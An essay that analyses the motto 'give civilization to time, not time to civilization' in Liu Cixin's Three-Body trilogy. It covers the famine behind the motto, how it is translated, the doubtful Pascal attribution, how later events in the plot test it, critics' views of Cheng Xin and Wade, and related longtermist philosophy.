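# "Give Civilization to Time, Not Time to Civilization": A Motto in Liu Cixin's Three-Body Trilogy

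## Where does the motto appear, and what does it mean there?

"Give the years civilization, rather than give civilization years" is a literal English translation of 给岁月以文明，而不是给文明以岁月, a slogan in the science fiction of the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin. It means that the quality of civilized life matters more than how long a civilization lasts. In Liu's story, the slogan arises from a famine that killed most of humanity, which was caused by an attempt to save humanity from an alien invasion still centuries away.

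Liu's trilogy, *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, consists of *The Three-Body Problem* (serialized in a magazine in 2006 and published as a book in 2008), *The Dark Forest* (2008) and *Death's End* (2010). In the first novel Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist whose father was killed by a Maoist mob, makes contact with the planet Trisolaris and urges its inhabitants to conquer Earth. The Trisolarans need a new home because their planet has an unstable orbit around three suns and will eventually fall into one of them. Their fleet needs about four centuries to reach Earth. To keep humanity from catching up in the meantime, they send ahead sophons, intelligent subatomic particles that spy on Earth and sabotage its particle accelerators. Quillette's *China, the West, and The Three-Body Problem* (2024) explains that engineers can still improve whatever existing physics allows, but there can be no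 new breakthroughs in physics itself.

Liu introduces and explains the motto in Part III of *The Dark Forest*, though readers sometimes credit it to *Death's End*. Goodreads' *The Dark Forest Quotes* lists the published English wording, which is much freer, under the earlier book. The Great Ravine, the half-century of famine and collapse behind the motto, comes up again in *Death's End*, where Liu mentions that the works of many old writers, including Poe, disappeared in it.

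### The obelisk and the lunch

The character who comes across the motto has slept through the events that produced it. Luo Ji is a sociologist and one of four Wallfacers, people to whom the United Nations gives enormous resources to devise a defence and keep it in their heads, the one place where the sophons cannot spy. Human allies of the Trisolarans infect him with an engineered virus, and he goes into hibernation to wait for a cure. He wakes 185 years later, in Year 205 of the Trisolar Crisis. (Liu's characters count the years from the time they learned of the invasion, and the count has a second column: in the chapter that the publisher printed as an extract, Macmillan's *Year 3, Crisis Era*, the heading also gives the distance of the fleet, 4.21 light-years.)

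Luo Ji wakes in a rich, confident society. According to SuperSummary's *The Dark Forest*, a chapter-by-chapter guide, most major cities are now underground, the new Beijing a kilometre down, and the human fleet has over a thousand more ships than the 300 expected from Trisolaris. People hope to negotiate peace with the Trisolarans soon, and Luo Ji's own project has become a joke. But an old computer virus designed solely to kill him turns the city's machines against him, and he leaves for the surface with Shi Qiang, the policeman who used to guard him. Much of the land there is desert. Shi Qiang's son, Shi Xiaoming, another former hibernator, farms on the surface with his wife and small child.

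Above ground, Luo Ji sees the Great Ravine Memorial. The motto is on an obelisk, among the sculpted arms of starving people. Without the arms, it could be mistaken for an ordinary inspirational civic slogan. Luo Ji went into hibernation before the Great Ravine began, so he cannot know what the words refer to.

Over lunch in New Life Village #5, survivors tell him what happened while he slept and what the motto meant to the people who lived through those events. They say the motto was adapted from an older saying about life and time.

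### How the Great Ravine came about

At the start of the Trisolar Crisis, governments had two broad ways to preserve human civilization: send a few people away or fight. *Leaving Gaia behind* (Kaminski, 2021) describes how state leaders first agreed on the more modest aim of building starships to carry a small part of humanity out of the fleet's path, but quickly dropped it. The United Nations later outlawed the whole idea of escape because it was tearing society apart. That left fighting, which placed a burden on everyone on Earth.

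The plans were expensive. They called for space elevators, fusion engines and eventually a fleet, all built from scratch using the physics that the sophons had left intact. Some people foresaw the scarcity. The blog synopsis *Liu's "The Dark Forest" (2008)* (2021) recounts how Zhang Beihai, a political officer in the new Chinese space force, warns in Year 8 that resources will be tighter in the far future and that defeatism will spread. He takes the shortage as given and proposes putting political officers into hibernation so that they can wake up later and strengthen their successors' morale.

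The economy shifted to war production and declined under the strain. To free more resources for the military, governments lifted environmental protections, and anyone who defended them risked a charge of treason. The charge had some basis in Liu's world, since a radical environmentalist had helped found the organisation of humans who wanted the Trisolarans to win. The threat of being charged also silenced the people most likely to object to what came next. Farmland turned to desert across much of the world, political order broke down, and famine spread. In about fifty years the population fell from 8.3 billion to 3.5 billion.

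That is a loss of 4.8 billion people, or 58 percent. The same synopsis dates the start of the famine to Year 28, so when the half-century ended, the Trisolarans were still some three centuries away and none of their ships had fired on anyone. LitCharts' *The Dark Forest Study Guide* interprets the name "Great Ravine" as a reference to the Great Depression, which is plausible, but the event was far worse than the Depression.

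The politics of the collapse matter as much as the harvests. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, lists authoritarianism and militarism beside environmental ruin among its causes, and points out that Liu had already shown where they lead in Trisolaris, which has been under threat of destruction for its whole history and is a totalitarian society modeled on twentieth-century fascism. On this reading, humanity spent the early Trisolar Crisis turning into a poorer copy of its enemy, and did so for the same reason, because a government whose only aim is survival can justify almost any demand on its people.

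### What the survivors concluded

The survivors ask Luo Ji to imagine holding a starving child, and whether he would care about the child or the continuation of human civilization. They think anyone who has been in that position knows the answer is the child. They conclude that civilization exists for people, so it makes no sense to sustain it by sacrificing them.

The example of the child shows why people would resist. Hardly any parent will accept the trade, so a policy that needs billions of parents to accept it will have to rely on force. Liu had already shown how little the distant future motivates people. According to LitCharts' *The Dark Forest Summary*, Luo Ji ignores his duties as a Wallfacer and enjoys his country estate until the United Nations puts his wife and daughter into hibernation, to sleep until the final battle. He starts work once someone he loves will be living in the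 far future. The starving had no such tie to the year 400, and the child they loved was in the present.

None of that shows that the trade is wrong, though, because a parent would put their own starving child ahead of many things, including other people's starving children. The moral argument has to rest on the conclusion. If a civilization gets its value from the lives people lead in it, then a government that starves its citizens to preserve civilization is sacrificing what makes it valuable.

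A planner from Year 20 could have replied that the people alive when the fleet arrives are people too, and that the hardship was for their sake. That is a serious answer in principle, but the facts of Liu's story weaken it. With the sophons blocking basic physics, nobody could honestly promise the hungry that their sacrifice would win the war. A famine that more than halves the population also leaves far fewer of the descendants it was endured for. The survivors are therefore weighing a certain and enormous loss against a doubtful gain centuries later. That trade is much easier to reject than sacrifice for the future in general, so their argument is strongest as a judgment on the Great Ravine.

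In this context, to "give civilization years" means to buy more time for it, whatever life within it becomes, as the governments before the Great Ravine tried to do. To "give the years civilization" means to make life fit for human beings in whatever time there is, even if nobody knows how long that will be.

The survivors say the experience gave society "civilization immunity". The term treats the willingness to sacrifice people so that civilization could continue as a disease, one that nearly killed humanity and left it resistant. The next time a government demands such a sacrifice, society is supposed to recognise the demand and refuse. Zhang quotes the accompanying rule: "humanism comes first, and perpetuating civilisation comes second".

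Individuals had been refusing to put humanity's survival first all along. In Part I another Wallfacer, the former US defence secretary Frederick Tyler, travels through Japan, China and Afghanistan looking for pilots who will fly suicide missions against the fleet, and he comes away disappointed. After the Great Ravine the refusal became public policy. A law of Year 205 that banned the mental seal, a machine that imprints beliefs on people's minds, fits this policy well. The early space force had offered the machine to volunteers to give them faith in victory, although its inventor, the Wallfacer Bill Hines, had secretly set it to instil defeatism. A society that still put survival first would have had an obvious use for a machine meant to give soldiers unshakeable faith.

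The rule is milder than the motto. It ranks continuation second, so a government may still prepare for the invasion with whatever remains after people have enough to eat and a decent life. Continuation gives way only when the two aims conflict. The motto's "rather than" sounds like a refusal to care about duration at all, which is probably fitting on an obelisk among starving arms. The survivors are not telling Luo Ji that humanity should wait for the Trisolarans without preparing, and the society around them has not done so.

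### What came after

Revolutions brought new governments to power, which ended their space programmes and spent the resources on people who were alive at the time. Food production recovered, and then living standards did too. According to SuperSummary, people had given up hope for the future and begun to live for the present.

Then technology advanced rapidly as well. Liu credits the "emancipation of human nature," a phrase Zhang quotes. Culture and invention both flourished once people stopped obsessing over survival. This may not convince some readers as economics, since war economies have produced plenty of technology and Liu presents the link between freedom and invention as future history, without giving a mechanism. It does at least explain how a society with less than half of its former population, and much of its land under sand, could overtake the one that had starved itself for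 progress.

Eventually technology improves enough for people to resume the war effort without going hungry. They build American, European and Asian fleets, which have become independent powers by Year 205, and set constitutional limits on the resources that war preparations can use. These limits write the motto into law by allowing a defence but forbidding another Great Ravine. However, all of this progress takes place within the old physics, and a single Trisolaran probe later destroys nearly the whole force.

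Nobody knows that at the time of the lunch, which matters for interpreting what the survivors say. The argument from the child implies that people come first even if civilization ends sooner as a result. The recovery suggests, more comfortably, that putting people first is also the best way to make civilization last. In Year 205 everyone can believe both, because the ships are there as evidence. But someone who holds the motto because it seems to work is treating it as a strategy and would have to give it up if it failed, while someone who holds it because of the child would keep it regardless of the size of the fleet. The memorial's sculptors chose the arms of the starving to accompany the words, which suggests that they meant the motto in the second way.

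## What do the words say, and did Pascal say them first?

The survivors' explanation fits the Chinese wording of the motto closely, but it fits the published English much less well. Someone who knows only the English could easily miss what the motto on the obelisk is a protest against.

### The Chinese and the English

The motto uses a formal Chinese construction, 给 A 以 B (*gěi* A *yǐ* B), which means "give A B". The recipient comes after 给 and the gift comes after 以, as in the stock phrase 给人以希望, "give people hope". In 给岁月以文明, the years (岁月, *suìyuè*) receive civilization (文明, *wénmíng*). The second half, 给文明以岁月, follows 而不是 ("rather than") and swaps the nouns, so civilization receives years. The motto therefore ranks one possible action above another.

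Both nouns are hard to translate into English. 岁月 combines the characters for "year" and "month" and suggests time as people live through it and remember it, whereas the word for time in physics is 时间. 文明 can be a noun for a society or an ordinary adjective meaning "civilized". In 给文明以岁月 it has to mean the society, because only a society can last for more years. In 给岁月以文明 it more naturally means the quality, roughly "make the years civilized". Swapping the nouns therefore also changes the sense of 文明, from a civilized way of living to the society that governments wanted to keep going. English "civilization" has both senses too, though most people think of the society first.

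Joel Martinsen's English translation of *The Dark Forest* renders the motto as "Make time for civilization, for civilization won't make time," according to Goodreads. This keeps the repetition and sounds like an inscription on a monument. But the Chinese ranks two goals, and the English drops one of them, giving civilization more years. The motto becomes advice to make time for civilization, with a warning that civilization won't make time. A reader of the English might think the governments before the Great Ravine had been too busy, when in the Chinese, they chose the wrong goal.

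The opening words are a bigger problem. To make time for something usually means to set aside part of the day for it, and in that sense "make time for civilization" is a fair, if soft, version of "give the years civilization". Taken more literally, it means obtaining more time for civilization, which is the policy that starved people. In the novel the context prevents this misreading, since nobody could read the survivors' account of the famine and think they approve of it, but a page of quotations leaves that context out.

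Martinsen may have had a good reason for his choice, because he had to translate two sayings that matched. In Nat Eliason's highlights from the novel, Luo Ji recites the motto from the window, and the conversation turns to what it means. In the English edition, a former economist calls it an adaptation of an old saying from the "Golden Age", the characters' name for the years before the Crisis, but doesn't name an author. The saying is almost certainly the toast in Goodreads' *Remembrance of Earth's Past Quotes*: "Make time for life, or life won't make time." The motto replaces "life" with "civilization". A literal translation of the motto would have needed an equally literal version of the toast, and "give time life, rather than give life time" would sound unnatural as a toast.

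Liu may have approved the result. According to the publisher's note in the Dutch edition, *Het donkere woud* (2021), Martinsen adapted the Chinese in some places for Western readers and worked closely with Liu on those changes, though they may not have discussed this line. The Dutch translators worked from Martinsen's English, so their version isn't independent evidence of what the Chinese means.

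A footnote giving the literal meaning would have solved most of this, but Martinsen used few footnotes. Shannon Fay, who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons, found his style plain and his notes mostly dry comments on things like currency rates. She missed the kind of notes on Chinese history and culture that Ken Liu had included in his translation of the first novel.

### The older saying and Pascal

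Chinese readers tend to quote the older saying as 给时光以生命，而不是给生命以时光, "give time life, rather than give life time", and credit it to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer. It has exactly the same grammar as the motto, with 生命, "life", in place of "civilization" and 时光, another literary word for time, in place of "the years". The saying is a convincing source for Liu's motto.

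The attribution to Pascal circulates without a reference to any particular work, and it is unclear who first made it. The economist in the English edition doesn't credit Pascal, and no known passage in Pascal has this wording. "Golden Age" would also be an odd label for a saying from the 1650s, although an old saying could still have been popular in the years before the Crisis.

Pascal seemed a plausible source because he wrote about time a great deal. The IntraText concordance to his *Pensées* ("Thoughts") lists 129 uses of the word "time" in an English version. Quotations are also hard to check against the book. Nagase (永瀬, 2011) explains in *パスカルと時間* ("Pascal and Time") that the *Pensées* collects fragments Pascal left at his death, with drafts for an unfinished defence of Christianity at their centre. Editors long arranged the fragments by their own judgement because Pascal's plan was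 not discovered until the mid-twentieth century, and then only in part. The same fragment can therefore have a different number in each edition.

The closest real passage is number 172 in Léon Brunschvicg's edition. Pascal says that people are never content with the present. They try to hurry the future or hold on to the past, and so "wander in the times which are not ours", in the translation that appears in Veritas Journal's *Blaise Pascal on the Past, the Future, and the Present*. The present usually hurts, he explains, so people look away from it. When it is pleasant, they are sorry to see it go and try to prop it up by arranging for a future they may never reach. They treat the past and the present as means, and only the future as an end. "So we never live, but we hope to live," Pascal concludes, and people who are always preparing to be happy never will be.

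Some of Pascal's passage describes the Great Ravine rather well. Governments treated the living as means to a battle three centuries away, and the sophons had put much of what those governments were trying to arrange out of their power. But Pascal is complaining about where people direct their attention, not comparing a long life with a good one. His complaint would apply just as much to a man who expected to die at forty and spent every day thinking about thirty-nine. Someone could also accept the whole passage and still want as many years as possible, each lived in the present. The motto is about what to do when duration and quality compete, a question Pascal doesn't raise here.

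Pascal's wider purpose makes him a still less likely source. He wanted to bring unbelievers back to religion, so he was hardly inviting them to enjoy the present. In his wager, the most famous argument in the *Pensées*, the believer stakes this short life to win an eternity of happy life, so how long the good life lasts matters a good deal to his argument. A very loose paraphrase of fragment 172 could still have reached Liu, but in that case the ranking of quality over duration came from the paraphrase.

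### The English adage

English has a much closer match with a better-documented history. GBH (2017), in a radio commentary on false quotations, traces similar wording to a 1910 advertisement for a laxative called DeWitt's Little Early Risers, which promised to add both years to your life and life to your years.

The version that ranks life above years appears in 1947. In *Adage*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2012) quotes a *Chicago Tribune* advertisement from that year for *The Second Forty Years*, a book on ageing by the physician Edward J. Stieglitz. The important thing, according to the advertisement, is "not how many years in your life, but how much life in your years". A columnist in the *Hartford Courant* repeated the line under Stieglitz's name in 1949, and Adlai Stevenson, then running for president, used a version of it in October 1952 when he urged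 students to live freely. The version that wishes for more of both was still in use in July 1952, when a garden exhibit took "more years in your life and more life in your years" as its theme.

People began crediting the line to Abraham Lincoln much later. The earliest example O'Toole found is in an Illinois newspaper from May 2000. In February 2017 the Republican National Committee tweeted the line with a picture of the Lincoln Memorial.

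Something similar may have happened with Pascal. As GBH's commentator points out, most false attributions aren't attempts to deceive. People repeat a line and polish it, and eventually someone attaches a famous name that makes it sound wiser. The Chinese saying credited to Pascal could pass for a translation of Stieglitz's advertisement, and the English adage was circulating in the decades before Liu wrote, which fits the "Golden Age" better than the seventeenth century does. Still, no document connects the adage to Liu, and swapping two nouns is simple enough that several people could have thought of it independently. The adage parallels the motto, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the source.

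### From a life to a civilization

The older saying, whoever said it first, is advice to one person, and the survivors apply it to all of humanity. As personal advice it is hard to dispute. The blog post *Life lessons from the three body problem* (2024), by a reader about to start the third novel, takes it as a warning against putting off enjoyment until some goal is reached, and recommends balancing work towards goals with appreciating the journey.

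One person can strike that balance because the same person does the work and enjoys the result. Someone who puts off travelling until retirement will probably live to do it. A farmer who starved in Year 40 of the Trisolar Crisis was never going to see Year 400, so "don't postpone living" hardly describes what went wrong for him. Even if the plan had worked, the good life would have gone to somebody else.

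Stieglitz's advice also depends on the fact that people have to die. Their years run out whatever they do, and the extra ones that careful living adds are often frail, so it makes sense to pay attention to what fills the years they have. Civilizations end too, in Liu's universe often violently, but nothing like ageing limits how long they last or makes their later years feeble. If humanity survived the Trisolaran invasion, it might have thousands of good years afterwards. A person who prefers quality to duration usually gives up a little time at the end of life, but a civilization with the same preference might give up most of the time it could have had, which counts against applying the proverb to civilizations.

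The lack of a single point of view supports the survivors' argument, at least at first. Someone who diets miserably in order to reach ninety-five endures the hardship and gets the benefit, and can decide halfway through that it isn't worth it. No one can do that for a civilization, because no one lives through both the famine and the rescue it was supposed to bring. John Rawls made a related objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that it takes a way of choosing that is reasonable for one person and applies it to a society, as if the people in it were not separate. A planner who thinks humanity should go hungry now for the sake of its later years is making that mistake. It is particular people who would go hungry, and the survivors make Luo Ji notice them by asking about the starving child.

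But the survivors can't treat humanity as one person either. A patient may refuse a treatment that would add two bad years to her life, because the years are hers. People alive in one century don't have the same authority over the next. If they choose to live well and let civilization end sooner, they are also deciding for people who would have lived later, and those people can't agree to it any more than the child could agree to starve. The proverb is persuasive because it is about one person deciding about her own life, and neither the planners nor the survivors were doing that. The survivors could have condemned the Great Ravine without the proverb, because the rescue was so doubtful.

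## Do the novels and their author side with the motto?

The recovery after the Great Ravine is the trilogy's best evidence for the motto, since the society that refused further sacrifice ended up with the stronger fleet. Then the first Trisolaran probe arrives, and much of what follows in *The Dark Forest* and *Death's End* seems to count against the motto.

### The probe and the five ships

By Year 205 humanity is so confident that it takes the probe, a smooth object people call the droplet, for a peace offering. The fleets line up in close formation to receive it. The droplet rams through one ship after another, and the ships' weapons have no effect on it.

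Zhang Beihai, the political officer from the early space force, has come out of hibernation by then and doesn't share the confidence. *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* describes him as the only person in those optimistic years to foresee that Earth had no chance, which he hid from both humans and Trisolarans. Just before the battle, he hijacks the warship *Natural Selection* and heads out of the solar system because he believes civilization can only survive away from Earth.

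The defeat ends the hope that a humane society would also be safe, but it doesn't show that a harsher one would have won. Because basic physics was blocked, a population that kept starving for another century would have faced the same droplet with much the same weapons. A better criticism is that comfort made people careless. They had no good reason to think the droplet was a gift, and a more frightened society might at least have spread its ships out.

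The fate of *Natural Selection* is harder for a believer in the motto to explain away. Four ships set out to capture Zhang Beihai but join him after the defeat, making five ships with about 2,000 people on each. As LitCharts explains, there is too little fuel for all five to reach their destination, and no single ship has room for everybody. The crews think killing the others would be a terrible wrong, but they can't find another way for anyone to live. Each crew also has to assume that the other four have reasoned the same way. Zhang Beihai tells his own people that a new civilization means a new morality, and that their descendants may find this entirely normal. Another ship attacks seconds before he can fire. According to Wang and Li, in *The Survival Theme of the Science Fiction “The Three Body Problem” Trilogy* (2018), surviving crews took spare parts and their companions' bodies to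 supply the voyage.

This is the same bargain as in the Great Ravine, but this time it works. One ship, *Blue Space*, escapes. According to Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, four centuries later the people of *Blue Space* and another ship, *Gravity*, have found four worlds to live on. The crews also had better grounds than the old planners, because if nobody on the five ships had killed anyone, everyone would probably have died. So a person could condemn the famine and still excuse the killings. But the rule that humanism comes first would have forbidden the killings, and nearly all the humans who outlast the solar system are alive because somebody broke that rule.

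Earth keeps to the rule. It tricks the crew of *Bronze Age*, who had also killed to survive, into coming home, and tries them for crimes against humanity. One officer tells the court that humans lost in space need only five minutes to reach totalitarianism.

### Cheng Xin and Thomas Wade

After the defeat, Luo Ji saves Earth with a theory about why the universe is silent. He starts from two axioms that Ye Wenjie gave him: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep expanding while the universe's matter stays constant. No civilization can tell whether a distant one means well, and a weak neighbour may leap ahead in technology before anyone notices. So the safest course is to destroy any civilization that reveals its position, as a hunter in a dark forest might shoot at any sound. Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the location of Trisolaris, which would also reveal Earth's,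 and the Trisolarans back down.

The axiom about survival and the motto could both be true, since the axiom describes what civilizations pursue and the motto is about what makes one worth having. The theory raises a different difficulty for the motto. Good behaviour at home does not protect a civilization, because from light-years away a humane civilization looks the same as a cruel one.

Luo Ji becomes the first Swordholder, the person who can send the broadcast, and the peace lasts for decades. People start to worry about his unchecked power and elect Cheng Xin, an aerospace engineer who has hibernated since the early years of the Crisis, to replace him. In Moegirlpedia's account, she decides to stand after a mother in the crowd puts a baby in her arms. Holding the baby, she realises that she thinks of the people of this era as her children. The scene recalls the survivors of the Great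 Ravine asking Luo Ji to imagine holding a child.

The Trisolarans, who have studied the candidates, put Luo Ji's degree of deterrence at about 90 percent and Cheng Xin's at 10. The moment she takes over the switch, their probes head for the three antennas on Earth that could send the broadcast. She has ten minutes, can't bring herself to doom two worlds, and throws the switch away.

The Trisolarans then order humanity into Australia and a third of Mars. Once the move is complete, they destroy the power supply in Australia, forbid people to use electricity to grow food, and tell them to live for three months by eating one another. A broadcast that *Gravity* had sent from deep space rescues humanity. It makes the solar system too dangerous to be worth conquering, and the Trisolaran fleets turn away. Another civilization destroys Trisolaris, and people on Earth wait for the same to happen to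 them.

Cheng Xin's choice is a less clear test of the motto than it looks. Deterrence had already failed when she had to decide, and using the switch meant condemning everyone on both planets, so she wasn't choosing a good life over a long one. Judged by the results, though, she chose badly. The dates of the novel's eras in The New Inquiry's *Death Immortalized* (2016) imply that Earth lasted well over a century after *Gravity*'s broadcast. If she had sent the broadcast herself, humanity could have had those years without the forced resettlement in Australia, although she had only ten minutes to work that out.

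The election bears on the motto more directly. Deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that one would do something monstrous, which is hard for a public that has learned never to sacrifice people for survival. Thomas Wade, Cheng Xin's former boss at an intelligence agency, scored 100 percent, and he had tried to murder her to keep her out of the post. It is to the voters' credit that they wouldn't have wanted him, but that reluctance left them with a threat that nobody believed.

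Cheng Xin's other decision involves Wade. Scientists offer three ways to survive the coming strike. People can live in space cities sheltered behind the giant planets, slow down light around the solar system so that nothing inside could ever threaten anyone outside, or build ships that travel at the speed of light. Governments build the cities and ban the ships. The ships would leave trails for other civilizations to notice, and, according to a passage in SuperSummary's *Death's End*, the rich could escape at the last minute and leave billions behind. Cheng Xin hands her company to Wade so that he can work on the ships anyway. She goes back into hibernation on the condition that he wake her if the work ever endangers human lives and accept her decision as final.

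Wade wakes Cheng Xin when his city is close to war with the government. His men have antimatter bullets that could destroy other space cities, and his engine can already move a small piece of her hair. She tells them to surrender. Wade pleads with her, saying that people who lose their human nature lose much, but people who lose their bestial nature "lose everything". Then he keeps his promise and gives up, and the government executes him. Fifty-six years later, an unknown civilization flattens the solar system into two dimensions. The space cities offer no protection, and only a light-speed ship can outrun the collapse. Luo Ji had restarted the research with Wade's scientists, and Cheng Xin and her friend AA escape on the only such ship.

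Wade's line is the nearest thing in the trilogy to a reply to the motto. It reverses the motto's order of priority. His reason is that the dead have no human nature either, so whatever keeps people alive has to come first. That is a good argument for treating survival as necessary, but it doesn't follow that survival is sufficient, or worth any sacrifice. Wade's own conduct doesn't fit the line very well, since putting his bestial nature first would have meant breaking his promise and fighting.

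Still, this is a real test, and the motto does badly if survival is the measure. Cheng Xin had to weigh many deaths in the near future against a benefit that nobody could guarantee. People faced a similar choice before the Great Ravine, and she chose as its survivors would have. The people of the space cities got fifty-six more years of peace and then died. A few ships with Wade's engines would have left most of them behind anyway. But such ships leave regions of slowed light in their trails, so the engines might in time have given everybody a shield. This outcome contradicts the comfortable belief of Year 205 that putting people first is also the best way to last.

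### Stones on Pluto

Before the end, Luo Ji looks after a museum on Pluto, built to preserve a record of human civilization after everyone has gone. The words "Earth Civilization" stand on the surface in four Chinese characters, each big enough to hold a city. The museum's designers looked for a way to store information for hundreds of millions of years, and the best method they found was carving words into stone.

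The museum takes "giving civilization years" to its limit. It would preserve a civilization's name, art and records for longer than any society could last, with nobody left to live in it. Someone who values civilization for the lives people lead in it should find this a very poor substitute, and Luo Ji thinks of the place as a tomb. Still, people evidently care about such traces even when they expect no one to see them. Cheng Xin and AA fly to Pluto to scatter the collection in space, so that the pieces will stay recognisable when the planet is flattened. They leave with famous paintings on board, and Luo Ji stays behind.

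Liu uses carved stone again near the end of the book, to very different effect. An accident with slowed light separates Cheng Xin from AA, and almost nineteen million years pass before Cheng Xin returns to the planet where she left her. She digs and finds a rock with four lines cut into it. AA and Yun Tianming, the man Cheng Xin had hoped to meet there, had lived out their lives together on the planet and been happy. No civilization descended from them. The message has survived all that time, but it matters to Cheng Xin because of the ordinary human lifetime it records, which makes the scene one of the closest in the trilogy to the spirit of the motto.

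### Blaming and defending Cheng Xin

Many Chinese readers detest Cheng Xin. Zhang reports that they call her *shengmu*, "holy mother", for compassion that badly harms others, and *baizuo*, "white left", an insult for progressives. A columnist on the website Sohu treats her as a satire of feminists and equal-rights activists. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the Communist Youth League's official account received more than 80,000 votes for an answer comparing Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. The legal scholar Chen Qi makes a more academic version of the charge, calling Cheng Xin's contemporaries "last men", Francis Fukuyama's term for people whom peace and prosperity have left without ambition. A similar complaint appears in English in the newsletter From the New World, which describes a cycle in *Death's End* in which individual geniuses save humanity and social consensus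 dooms it.

Zhang also finds readers citing Wade's line as a self-evident truth. In the posts she quotes, no one answers it with the motto. Zhang herself brings up the rule that humanism comes first, and remarks that the story might have become a critique of emergency politics at that point if the droplet had not wiped out the progress.

Some of the hostility is based on a forged letter. In the last chapter, the universe can be reborn only if civilizations return the matter they have taken for private miniature universes. Cheng Xin returns nearly all of hers but keeps a five-kilogram ecosystem in a glass ball, and the published novel leaves the outcome open. According to Moegirlpedia, a letter attributed to Liu circulated for years, claiming that in his original ending those five kilograms doomed the universe. Liu has said the letter is fake.

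McCombs and Springer, in a conversation about the novel for the website Fiction Unbound, read the same ending as vindicating her idealism. They argue that suspicion and self-interest can no longer keep anyone alive, and that only cooperation and sacrifice could restart the universe. This reading is generous, since nobody learns whether the restart worked. It also vindicates her when hardly any human civilization is left to benefit. More usefully, they observe that no species in these books escapes death, however ruthless it is. If every civilization ends, Wade's way only postpones the end, and it is reasonable to ask what the extra time is like.

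Other critics object to the choice itself. Berard (2018), in *The Dark Forest and Its Discontents*, compares the set-up of Cheng Xin's decisions to the death traps in a horror film. Berard argues that Liu makes compassion feminine and then makes it fatal, although he doesn't condemn her, and other characters tell her that nobody could have known what was right. Dan Wang, in *Liu Cixin’s Three Body Trilogy* (2016), was surprised by how often Liu calls the future "feminized", and noticed that the more advanced aliens are all totalitarian, as if they had traded freedom for survival. English readers may have a milder version, since Liu has said that a feminist editor made over a thousand changes to the second book.

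The charge of rigging is fair, and it applies to the evidence on both sides. Liu decided that kindness would lose the solar system and that freedom would bring back prosperity after the famine, so neither outcome is evidence about real societies. Liu also does not always set kindness against survival. Zhang points to Liu's earlier story *The Village Teacher*, in which a dying schoolteacher makes his pupils memorise Newton's laws, and their answers persuade aliens to spare the Earth.

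### What Liu says for himself

Liu gives good lines to both Wade and the survivors of the famine, so readers can't infer his own opinion from either. His practical judgements tend to put the collective first. Econlib's *Against Political Art* quotes a New Yorker interview in which he called China's one-child policy vital because he saw no other way to deal with the growing population. Wang and Li quote him as saying that morality is an expedient for collective survival that changes with the environment, so it isn't very sacred.

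They also trace the darkness of the trilogy to his job. Liu told Beijing Youth Daily in 2015 that the power plant where he worked had to close to reduce emissions, and that it employed 2,000 people while a new one would need only 400. He linked the closure to the Copenhagen climate talks of December 2009, so it could have affected *Death's End* but not *The Dark Forest*.

Liu doesn't offer his universe as a model for life on Earth, however. In his essay *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (2014), he says he imagined the worst universe in the hope that people would strive for the best possible Earth. That hope is compatible with following the motto in ordinary times. He objects to people who would keep to it in an emergency, and his criticism of Cheng Xin is harsher than her portrayal in *Death's End*. In remarks that Zhang quotes, he says that she cares about a peaceful conscience and ignores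 the consequences of her principles. Truly selfless people would think of humanity as a whole, he says, and "sacrificing one's conscience is much harder than sacrificing one's life". The writer Kun Kun, in *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars*, likewise observes that Liu treats mankind as a unified whole.

Liu had put the case more brutally in 2007, in a debate with the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan. According to Gorky's list of its contents, the Russian edition of Liu's essays reprints the debate as "Why are people worth saving?" Liu asked Jiang whether, if the two of them and the woman chairing the discussion were the last people alive, he would eat her if the men could survive no other way. Jiang said no. He thought the three should stick together even if they all died, because a humanity that had lost its humaneness was as good as extinct. Liu said he would certainly eat her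 and that refusing was irresponsible. He argued that the two men would be carrying all that remained of human culture, including Shakespeare and Einstein, and that if they chose inhumanity now, humanity would have "a chance to be reborn".

The two men are using different senses of 文明. For Liu, civilization is something the survivors carry, so it perishes if they do. For Jiang, it is a way of treating people, so eating the woman would destroy what they were trying to save. But Jiang doesn't answer one point in Liu's favor. If everyone dies, nobody will ever behave decently again, whereas guilty survivors might have decent descendants, as the crew of *Blue Space* apparently do.

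Liu's own example can't lead to that future, because two men who have eaten the last woman can't have descendants. He could fix that by changing who is in it. Zhang's objection, that only the men get to choose, would be harder to fix. The woman might have offered herself or suggested drawing lots, but Liu put the question to Jiang. Like the farmers who starved in the Great Ravine, she is sacrificed for a future that other people have decided on. In *The Dark Forest*, published the following year, the people at the lunch table, who know what a famine is like, give an answer much closer to Jiang's.

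## Does it matter more that civilization lasts or what it is like?

Liu and Jiang were arguing about the last three people alive. Philosophers have asked a similar question about humanity as a whole, especially those who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. No longtermist seems to have quoted the motto, but several have tried to work out how much survival is worth and why. We need to know this to decide whether a civilization's quality should come before its survival.

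The philosopher Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, sets out a puzzle about extinction. A catastrophe that ended humanity would kill billions of people, but billions of people are going to die anyway, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that other people ordinarily outlive them, and it isn't obvious why that should matter so much.

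### Why survival might matter

One answer is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as people think a great work of art or a natural wonder is. Frick (2017) argues for this view in *On the survival of humanity*, calling such value "final value". On this view, the right response to something with final value is to keep it in existence. The argument doesn't depend on the claim that adding another happy person always makes the world better. Many people doubt that claim, since a couple who decide against a third child don't seem to have made the world worse. People who doubt it can still think the end of humanity would be terrible.

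A drawback of Frick's view is that it is somewhat vague about what has to survive. *'Humanity'*, a paper that discusses the view, notes this and adds that people tend to use the word "humanity" for something like a corporate body, independent of the human beings in it. The survivors of the Great Ravine had good reason to distrust this usage.

Derek Parfit gave a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought the greater difference was between the two wars, although he believed most people would see it between peace and the first war. His reason was that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. On this view, survival matters because of the lives it makes possible, so even the Great Ravine was a far smaller loss than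 extinction would have been.

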